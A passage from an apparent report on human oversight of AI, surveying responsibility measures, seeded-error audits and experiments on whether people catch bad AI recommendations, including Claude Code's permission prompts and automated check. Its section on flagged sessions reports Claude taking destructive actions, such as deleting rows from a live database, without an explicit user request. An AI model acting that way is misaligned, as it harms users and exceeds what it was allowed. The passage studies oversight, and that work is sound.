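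Even 0.15 may overstate the reviewer's share. In Douer and Meyer's general formula, *Y* covers everything the automated part of the process measured, inferred and recommended, including the summary. If the reviewer tends to override when the summary sounds hesitant, some of the variation credited to her comes from the system. Adding information about the system to *Y* can only lower her share or leave it unchanged.

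Douer and Meyer also calculated what the share should be for a perfectly rational person who knows how accurate she and the system are. If she and the system have the same priorities, her share falls below 20% when the system is more than twice as good as she is at telling the two kinds of case apart, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as good. If they weigh the two kinds of mistake very differently, she should rely on the system less, and her share can rise to 40% or 50% even when the system is three times as good.

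They found that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share if timing is ignored. The measure depends only on how outcomes vary with recommendations, so it cannot capture Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch. It also assumes that the person and the system stay the same over time, so an auditor would have to recalculate it as a reviewer learned, got tired or lost confidence.

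### Two laboratory experiments

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested these predictions on students at Tel Aviv University. Participants played quality control workers in a factory. They saw a rectangle on a screen and had to accept or reject the item it stood for. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights overlapped. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the same item. Participants gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

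The first experiment had 60 participants. The two kinds of rectangle were hard to tell apart for half of them and easier for the other half. Everyone did 100 trials with a weak system, which classified 69% of items correctly, and 100 with a strong one, which was correct on 87%.

In the second experiment, all 30 participants had the harder rectangles and used two strong systems. One matched the participants' priorities. The other was extremely cautious, flagging 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of good ones.

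| Participants | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, same priorities | 12% | 43% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, very cautious | 73% | 85% |

Across the six conditions, predicted and measured shares rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98, but they did not always match. When weak participants used a strong system with the same priorities, their measured share was more than three times the prediction.

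These participants overestimated their own ability. In the first experiment, they and the system together were worse at telling good items from defective ones than the system alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the colored square. Their larger causal share made their decisions worse, so an insurer that rewarded its reviewers for a high causal share would encourage the same mistake.

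Participants were fairly good at judging their own contribution. Their average ratings in the six conditions correlated at 0.94 with the measured shares, although the ratings depended most on how good the system seemed. This result looks more encouraging than that of the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, where people with more options felt more responsible for a crash that nobody could have prevented. But Douer and Meyer's participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a claims reviewer may never find out.

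These early tests used students doing a simple task with no manager watching, and nobody seems to have repeated them with professional approvers. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) takes a broader approach with drivers of partly automated cars, combining measures of what they do with questionnaires about how much control they feel they have.

### Pivotality

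Computer scientists have also tried to measure a person's responsibility for a single outcome. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define it as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that person's choice. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so *N* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote could change the result, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

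A claims reviewer who works alone has a responsibility of 1 for every claim, since a different choice would always have changed the outcome. This is true of A, B and C, and of someone who approves everything without looking. The score is lower only when several people share a decision. If three reviewers all vote to refuse a claim, each has a responsibility of 1/2.

The formula can also assign equal responsibility to people with unequal influence. Suppose an insurer pays a disputed claim only if a senior doctor and at least one of two reviewers vote to pay, and all three vote to refuse. Each has a responsibility of 1/2, because one other person would have to switch before their own vote mattered. Yet payment requires the doctor's vote but only one of the reviewers' votes. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the formula for ignoring this difference and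 uses the Shapley value instead, which averages a person's contribution over every order in which people could join a group. This gives the doctor a share of 2/3 and each reviewer 1/6.

Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure of *blame*, which depends on what the person believed. They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows which. The one with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

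The three reviewers can have different degrees of blame for refusing a valid claim. If C thought there was a 2% chance that the claim was valid, her degree of blame is 0.02. A was almost certain that it was valid, so hers is close to 1. B's depends on whether we use what she believed or what she should have believed, and Chockler and Halpern note that what she should have believed may matter more in law. An auditor cannot find either belief in a log of decisions. The measure also leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so A's score does not reflect the pressure on her.

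### Testing the measures

A good measure of an approver's contribution should give sensible scores to approvers whose behavior is obvious. Suppose a reviewer decides every claim by tossing a coin and never opens a file. Her causal share is 1, the highest possible score, because the recommendation doesn't help predict her decisions. She has influenced about half of the outcomes without reviewing any of the claims.

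Another reviewer reverses every recommendation. She changes all 1,000 outcomes, but anyone who sees the recommendation can predict her choice perfectly, so her causal share is 0. For a reviewer who refuses every claim, the causal share is undefined, because her choices have zero entropy and the formula divides zero by zero.

A, B and C each score 0.15. A reviewer who reverses 15 refusals and 5 payments at random also scores 0.15, because the formula does not depend on whether an override is correct. C's low share is especially misleading. She would have reached the same 980 decisions without the system, but they add nothing to her share because the system reached them too.

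Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility, but they do not claim that a high share is enough. They mainly want to compare designs before anyone uses them, and the measure seems useful for that. If a designer calculates that even an ideal reviewer would have a share of 3%, the organisation should not promise claimants that a person will decide. But a share calculated from one reviewer's records does not show whether she is reviewing the recommendations.

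### Seeded errors and counterfactual cases

An auditor cannot tell from C's record whether she is following the facts or the recommendation, because the two usually agree. In a *seeded-error test*, the auditor slips known bad recommendations into the queue, so that the two conflict and the reviewer can follow only one.

Suppose the insurer takes 100 valid claims, attaches false recommendations to refuse them, and makes sure that no refusal takes effect. Assume that each of the three reviewers would notice 80 of the errors if she read the files alone. A corrects only 40% of the mistakes she notices, as before. B trusts her own reading over the summary only ten times. The results might look like this:

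| Condition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped in the ordinary queue | 32 | 10 | 80 |
| Errors stopped when the manager cannot see overrides | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| Errors noticed in a private first reading, before the recommendation appears | 80 | 80 | 80 |

These invented figures show why one test is not enough. Results from the ordinary queue distinguish C from A and B. To tell A from B, the insurer has to change something, such as who can see an override or when the recommendation appears. The private reading also shows that B's problem is not a lack of skill.

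The test needs a control, because the reviewer who reverses every recommendation would stop all 100 errors, and the coin-tosser would stop about 50. The insurer should also show reviewers similar claims with correct recommendations, and subtract the percentage of these that they overturn. The reviewer who reverses everything then scores 100 − 100 = 0, and the coin-tosser scores about 50 − 50 = 0. If C wrongly overturns 2% of the correct recommendations, she scores 80 − 2 = 78.

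An auditor can also use *counterfactual cases*, in which the recommendation stays the same but a fact changes. For example, two versions of a file could differ only in whether the treatment took place the day before or the day after the policy expired. If reviewers refuse both equally often, the date is not affecting their decisions, even if they give it as a reason.

If a reviewer stops eight of ten seeded errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, because the test is so small. She may also look harder if she knows she is being tested. The insurer can seed only the kinds of error it has thought of, and the most damaging kinds may be ones that nobody there has recognised.

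### Tracking and tracing

Seeded errors and counterfactual cases show what a reviewer's decisions respond to. Philosophers have made this kind of responsiveness part of their definition of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, wrote mainly about weapons and started from "guidance control", an idea from the debate on free will. They set two conditions, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) restates for AI in general:

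- **Tracking:** the human and the AI, taken together, respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and could do.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a system tracks a reason if and only if it would behave differently if the reason were different. A counterfactual case tests this directly. In C's office, the outcome would usually change if the claimant's entitlement changed. B's decisions track the recommendation, and track the entitlement only as far as the system does. A's decisions track the entitlement when a mistake is too obvious to let pass, and track her appraisal the rest of the time.

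The definition leaves open whose reasons should count. An insurer's process could perfectly track its managers' wish to save money and still fail every claimant with a valid claim. Baum and colleagues also discuss a distinction between *proximal* reasons, which bear closely on a single action, and *distal* reasons, such as long-term plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and merge correctly but still fail to track its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

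Someone who reviews one file at a time can't easily notice a failure of this second kind. Each extra refusal under a lower threshold might look defensible, even as the insurer drifts away from its commitment to pay valid claims. Baum and colleagues mainly discuss AI agents that take long series of small actions. They argue that checking every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, and that checking overall patterns may reveal harm too late. They recommend that people also decide in advance on rules, values and conditions for calling in a human, then inspect the results and revise.

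Tracing is a weak condition for judging approvers, because one suitable person anywhere in the design or use of the system is enough to satisfy it. If an engineer at the vendor fully understands the claims system and its moral stakes, the process may satisfy tracing even if the reviewer understands neither. We can use these conditions to judge whether a process as a whole is under human control, but not whether the person who signs has any control. It is also unclear on this account whether control comes in degrees, as *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out.

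### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, focus on the individual. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and hold that a person is effective if and only if she has four things:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and how to reduce it.
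- **Self-control:** she can choose any of the available actions and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do what her role requires.

All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the task. Still, the list works better than the causal share in obvious cases. The coin-tosser has causal power, but she has not tried to learn about the claims and evidently does not intend to review them.

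C has all four to some extent, though 90 seconds a file may leave her with too little epistemic access. B is harder to classify because she sees the evidence that a claim is valid but does not believe her own reading of it, so she arguably does not know the claim is valid. More information from the insurer might not improve her epistemic access at all.

A has causal power because her overrides take effect. Overriding is unattractive to her, but it is still a real option, unlike what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. She also has epistemic access. She could be said to lack self-control, which they say requires an overseer to be free in a relevant sense, but her problem fits better under intentions. They warn that someone who must file a report after each override may let errors through if she expects to have no good explanation for it. Similarly,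 A wants to protect claimants but also her own appraisal.

A needs more than better intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers can encourage fitting intentions by making the work motivating and satisfying, but doing so would not remove the penalty.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility. If A has all three, she is responsible for the bad refusals she signs, even though she is not an effective overseer. Their account also allows several people to be responsible for the same thing. A's manager knows about the penalty and can presumably remove it, so he is responsible for those refusals too.

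## Experiments on whether approvers catch bad recommendations

Researchers can measure how often people approve bad recommendations by planting some. Records of ordinary work don't allow this, because nobody knows how many of the recommendations were bad. In experiments with programmers and doctors, the share of bad recommendations that people stopped ranged from about one in seven to more than half. Some of the difference may come from how rare the errors were and how little people had to do to approve a recommendation.

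### One dangerous command in a coding session

Claude Code is a tool from Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer. It can show a permission prompt before it runs a command and wait for the user to approve. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for several subscription plans so that an automated check reviews each command and blocks dangerous ones. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describes an experiment that compared this check with human approvers.

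A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

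Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused just six that it had allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

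A deployer could use both the check and a human approver. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors and language models, argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two do not fail on the same cases. By that standard the testers added almost nothing. Together with the check they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. They refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The six extra commands are too few to support a firm conclusion, but some dangerous commands may look innocent to everyone.

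Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like habit or fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start.

Because each tester had only one command, we also cannot tell whether 143 testers were reliably careful or whether all 1,053 paid attention about one time in seven. The difference matters to a deployer, which could look for more careful approvers in the first case but would have to change the job in the second.

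The test environment could bias the result in either direction. Testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have checked commands less carefully than a developer whose own work could be deleted. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and real users of Claude Code approve 97% of their prompts.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and a low human score helped justify a change it wanted to make. Its announcement gives no figure for how often the testers or the check blocked safe commands in the experiment, so the result lacks the control that a seeded-error test needs. Still, 13.6% is so low that the true score would be reassuring only if the bias were very large.

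### An AI that got steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. The physicians had to give their own answer every time, whereas the testers could approve a command with one click and without forming any view of it.

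The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that its accuracy fell after every ten recordings. All of the last ten recommendations were wrong, and the screen showed a picture of the heart sound from a different recording as a further sign that something had broken.

| Recordings | AI accuracy | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
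|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Above 60%, but below their unaided accuracy |
| 21–30 | 50% | Above 50%, but below their unaided accuracy |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58% |

At first, the physicians would have done better by always following the AI. Later they overrode enough of its mistakes to outperform it, but they would have done even better without it. In the last block, every AI recommendation was wrong, and the physicians rejected 58% of them. The coding testers rejected a far smaller share of bad recommendations, but guessing at random between "normal" and "abnormal" would have led the physicians to reject 50%.

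Afterwards, six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed the decline.

Half of the physicians had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their classification. Psychologists call this technique *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think about the evidence first. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the final accuracy of physicians who judged first was 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

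Chance could explain this gap, which has a standard error of about 7 percentage points because each group had 24 people and their scores varied widely. The trial doesn't prove that judging first is harmful, but it provides no evidence that a first judgment protects people from a bad recommendation.

The physicians' first answers stayed about equally accurate from the first block to the last, so the physicians could still read a heart sound. They went wrong in the last block because they often gave the right answer, saw the AI's wrong one and switched. This is automation bias in the strict sense that Goddard's method requires.

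The same physicians also became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were no less accurate. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Reviewer B may have lost her confidence over years with a belittling supervisor, but these physicians lost a little of theirs within 40 recordings without being belittled. Schlicker and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, and the change was modest. Average confidence after the AI's answer fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

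Deferring was reasonable, given what the physicians had been told. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. She should expect the AI to be right in six out of every seven disagreements. She should also expect to disagree with it on only about two recordings in ten, but in the last block she would disagree on about eight. A single disagreement is weak evidence against the AI, so a physician who considers each recording separately will miss the strong evidence that comes from disagreeing on eight in ten.

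Hospitals and developers can see such patterns more easily than a doctor treating one patient. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they monitor systems for shifts across many cases and share accountability for malfunctions. The researchers also list limits of their trial. It took place in a laboratory, without patients or other clinical information, and the AI deteriorated far more quickly and completely than a real one normally would. Because the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, the trial cannot separate their effect from that of the AI's errors.

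### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

Discrimination can be harder to catch than a planted command or a wrong diagnosis, because each recommendation may look reasonable on its own. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were men from one other racial group, and the fifth was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers had checked that the four qualified candidates were about equally good.

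Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the simulated AI favored one group, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were sometimes influenced.

Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." But it is unclear what a participant should have caught. The candidates were equally qualified, so any one choice of a white candidate over an Asian one was defensible. Each participant made four choices, and the bias was visible only across many.

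*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that used both and favored men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

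The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues puts the rate at 55%. That is only slightly above the 50% expected from someone picking at random between two applicants, if the AI always had a favourite. The professionals evidently made many decisions on other grounds, including their own prejudices. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. An auditor who counted those overrides as catching bad recommendations would have rewarded discrimination.

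The experiment also gave people a reason to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed in an earlier task, and the generic AI predicted this more accurately (91–92%, against 85% for the fair AI). In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. So some of those who followed the generic AI may have noticed its bias and accepted it, in which case closer attention would not have changed their decisions.

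### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

People also follow bad advice from other people. To test whether they follow a machine's advice more readily, researchers can give everyone the same advice but tell some that it came from a machine and others that it came from a person.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical pieces of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, attributed either to a person or to an AI, and let them revise it. When the original mark was too harsh, the experts' revised mark was 22% further from the objective one if they believed an AI had given the original than if they believed a person had. When the original was too lenient, the attribution seemed to make little difference.

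*Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making* found that 1,345 Dutch civil servants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert. An earlier round with 904 citizens had found that people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, but the civil servants did not. The researchers tested the civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made officials warier, so the result might not hold elsewhere or last.

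These results do not necessarily conflict, since the tasks were different and the Dutch comparison was not based on how harsh the advice was. The education result is more worrying for the insurer, because a recommendation to refuse a claim is harsh advice, and the claimant suffers if the reviewer corrects it too little.

### People who overrode well

Older experiments on doctors were somewhat encouraging. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases, which means they overruled it more than half the time.

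Judges often override algorithmic recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, describes a trial of the PSA, a score that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. A high override rate is not necessarily good. The review also discusses evidence that judges sometimes depart from a recommendation because of racial bias.

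But in a study of 62 judges that the review describes, a minority outperformed the algorithm. They were less likely than their colleagues to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating features. When researchers added this information to a statistical model, it became better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting the others'. The successful judges seem to have used relevant facts consistently. The sample is small, however, and courts never learn what a detained defendant would have done if released.

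Student advisers at Georgia State University had a similar advantage when working with an algorithm that flagged students who might need help. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) estimates, from a randomised trial, that about two-thirds of their interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm did not have. Advisers can talk to a student and judges can hear a case, but the claims reviewer has less to add because she has only the file, which the system has also read.

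The same paper cites a less encouraging experiment by Sele and Chugunova, in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. An approver can override recommendations regularly and feel useful while still missing the worst errors.

Child welfare caseworkers also treat recommendations selectively. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) is a study of transcripts of real caseworker discussions, not an experiment. The caseworkers tended to disregard mid-range risk scores. This could be sensible, because such scores give them little information, but the pattern alone does not show whether their decisions improved.

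### Judging first and seeing evidence without a verdict

Like the heart-sound trial, a 2014 trial cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* had disappointing results for cognitive forcing. The technique failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors, although no AI was involved. However, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which Schlicker and colleagues cite, found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

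The procedure that follows a reviewer's first judgment may matter more than the judgment itself. In the heart-sound trial, a physician who disagreed with the AI could resolve the disagreement by accepting its answer. In the Swedish breast-screening study, radiologists discussed any scan that either the first radiologist or the AI had flagged, so the first radiologist could not withdraw a correct suspicion without discussion. An insurer that copied this arrangement would have to lock its reviewers' first answers, or Reviewer B would change hers.

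Some designers propose that an AI should present evidence without a recommendation. The heart-sound trial happens to offer a rough test of this. The physicians who judged first did so with the sound and two computer-generated pictures of it, before seeing the AI's recommendation. Whenever the AI's accuracy was 60% or lower, physicians did better at this stage than with its recommendation. With a more accurate AI, the result could easily be the opposite, because good recommendations also correct mistakes.

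### Explanations

Regulators and vendors often hope that an approver who can read the reasons for a recommendation will notice when they are bad. The main field experiment on this, from 2024, suggests that reasons can have the opposite effect. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*

MIT Solve, which funds social ventures, had to screen entries to a global health competition. Researchers gave 48 real entries to 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts and 156 volunteers from the wider community. The evaluators passed or failed each entry on objective criteria, which they could check against facts, and subjective criteria, which called for judgment. They sometimes worked alone, sometimes saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and sometimes saw the recommendation with written reasons.

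Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had either kind of AI help. They followed the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria if it gave reasons, but reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria. Experts were as susceptible to the AI's influence as volunteers.

The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. Evaluators who clicked more on a recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially if it came with reasons. They may have found mistakes by reading more closely, but they may also have already disagreed and been looking for support.

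More compliance would be welcome if it led to better decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), the next paper by the same researchers, analysed 3,002 decisions and found that people with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations. People given a bare recommendation and people given one with written reasons both made better decisions than people working alone, but the reasons brought no further improvement. The journalist Heather Wright, in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), quotes a later version of the paper as finding that only bare recommendations improved decisions.

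According to this later version, the reasons reduced "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a bad recommendation. Evaluators became particularly likely to accept wrong advice to reject an entry. The researchers counted a rejection as wrong if an independent expert panel would have passed the entry, though experts can also misjudge new ideas. Still, the result should concern an insurer whose reviewers read a fluent summary of why each claim should be refused.

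Explanations may still help people who know enough to judge them. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes a study in which explanations did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses but did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help them decide when to defer to the AI. But researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine (*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*) report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard a poor algorithm, even after an explanation of how it worked and several rounds of use.

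An explanation also has no effect if nobody reads it. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of who would default. They tended to avoid seeing the reasons for a prediction if those reasons would make them morally uncomfortable. Not knowing why the system recommends refusing someone a loan can make it easier to sign off on the refusal.

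### Fewer prompts, delays, training and pay

The fall from 17% to 5% in the coding study suggests that approvers would catch more if they had fewer prompts to approve. To test this properly, researchers would have to randomly assign testers few or many prompts and compare how often each group stopped the same command. The gain could be small, since testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

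Another existing technique is to make people wait before they see or accept a recommendation. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) mentions such delays but gives no effect size. A delay would presumably help only people who used it to think. The claims reviewer has 90 seconds for each file, so a compulsory ten-second wait would take 11% of her time unless she could read during it.

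*Give Me a Choice* examines a more drastic remedy, in which the AI leaves people only one action to select. In its analysis of the drone experiment, participants made better decisions under this restriction, as expected, because the AI was perfect and the remaining action was always right. If the AI had been wrong, they could not have chosen the correct action. Participants also felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and both effects grew over the ten rounds.

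Training has produced at least one measurable improvement. In the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links two ideas, in this case race and status. Taking the test before screening résumés could raise the selection of candidates who did not fit a job's stereotype by 13%. Employers use similar tests in unconscious bias courses. Participants took the test and screened the résumés in the same study, so the result does not show whether the effect would last.

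*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training approvers on cases where the system is known to be wrong. This seems sensible, because people who have only heard that a system is 96% accurate have little idea what its failures look like. But approvers might learn to spot only the kinds of error used in the training. A fair test would plant a different kind of error some weeks later and compare trained approvers with untrained ones.

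Deployers could also pay approvers according to results. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, all participants had a financial stake in the outcome, and they still followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. We would expect this if the discriminatory AI helped them earn more. Paying for results makes people care about whatever the employer measures, which may not include a claimant's right to fair treatment.

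Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that motivating people to oversee AI may become harder and more expensive as systems become more reliable. To see part of the reason, suppose that reading a file carefully costs a reviewer £1 worth of effort and always reveals any error, and that she receives a bonus only for errors she catches. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a bonus of £10 per error covers her effort. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the bonus must be £1,000. Her extra income would then depend on about one file a month, and she might reasonably decide to skim and accept the occasional missed bonus.

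None of these remedies has shown a large, dependable effect in the experiments described here. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of ways to support human judges, and likewise finds that people are hard to help when they can see the output of an AI they know is usually right.

### What participants had to lose

In most of these experiments, people could reject a recommendation without penalty. A coding tester who refused the dangerous command lost a few seconds. A physician who overrode the AI did not have to justify the decision to a department head, and no one in the hiring studies faced an upcoming performance review.

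In a laboratory, with no manager to mark her down, Reviewer A would catch as many errors as Reviewer C, and the researchers would conclude that she was an effective approver. Back at the insurer, she would go on signing bad refusals. Reviewer B would do badly in the laboratory, as some of the physicians did, and also at the insurer. Experiments like these test attention and competence fairly well and can reveal misplaced deference, but they hardly test whether an approver is free to reject a recommendation.

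Researchers could pay participants £10, deduct 50p for every override, right or wrong, and count how many planted errors they approve. This would show whether people respond to a small penalty they know about in advance. It would not reproduce the fear of losing a job, and ethics boards would not let researchers threaten participants' jobs to test that.

The interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that people bring some workplace attitudes into an experiment. The participants, who worked for real banks and personnel departments, spoke of putting the company's interests first, although the experiment involved no actual company. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A professional who asks for this may be unsure of her own judgment or of what her employer will tolerate.

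*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists authority, competence and information as separate conditions for effective oversight. An approver has authority only if overriding a recommendation carries "no career cost under a throughput metric", such as a target for files per hour. None of the experiments described here varied the career consequences of overriding.

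## Approval records from systems in use

Companies that use AI keep logs of what people approved, how quickly they did it and sometimes what happened afterwards. Unlike most experiments, these logs cover people doing their real jobs under real managers, but they seldom record which recommendations were bad.

### Prompts and plans in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many of them click by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. Careful and careless users could both produce this approval rate. Suppose ten in every 10,000 commands are dangerous. Careful users might reach 97% by refusing all ten, along with 290 safe commands that weren't what they wanted. Careless users might reach it by refusing one dangerous command and 299 safe ones.

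Claude can ask users to approve plans as well as commands, and they reject 39% of the plans. They are evidently willing to disagree with Claude and seem free to do so. This makes it less likely that they approve commands out of fear, like Reviewer A, or because they generally trust Claude over themselves, like Reviewer B. More probably, most commands are fine, so people have stopped reading them. The experiment in which testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands also points to inattention.

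However, the comparison isn't a fair test of users' attention. A user may reject a plan because she wants to change one step, while a single command leaves her less to improve. Plans may also contain more mistakes than commands, and people who ask for plans may be unusually careful.

Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Some rules allow any command. Others allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

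The 97% figure leaves out commands that ran without a prompt. If half of all commands ran this way and users approved 97% of the rest, 98.5% would go ahead. A user who writes a rule still makes a decision, once for a whole category of commands, and she bears much of the risk herself. If the claims reviewer wrote a rule to accept every refusal below £100, she would also be making a decision, but the claimants would bear the risk.

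### Harm in flagged sessions

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All the sessions came from account holders who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

Serious harm was more common under manual approval. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions, Claude did something at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database without an explicit request from the user. The rate in auto mode, which uses the automated check, was 2.4%. Harm was also more common under manual approval at every other level of severity Anthropic tested.

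These percentages do not show which mode is safer overall, because they cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the pipeline flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would have been seriously harmful, making auto mode slightly worse. Anthropic's announcement does not give the numbers needed to rule this out. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

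In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and Claude cannot make progress. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users therefore see fewer prompts, and a larger share of those prompts should matter. The announcement does not address whether users read them more carefully.

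### Human review inside AI companies

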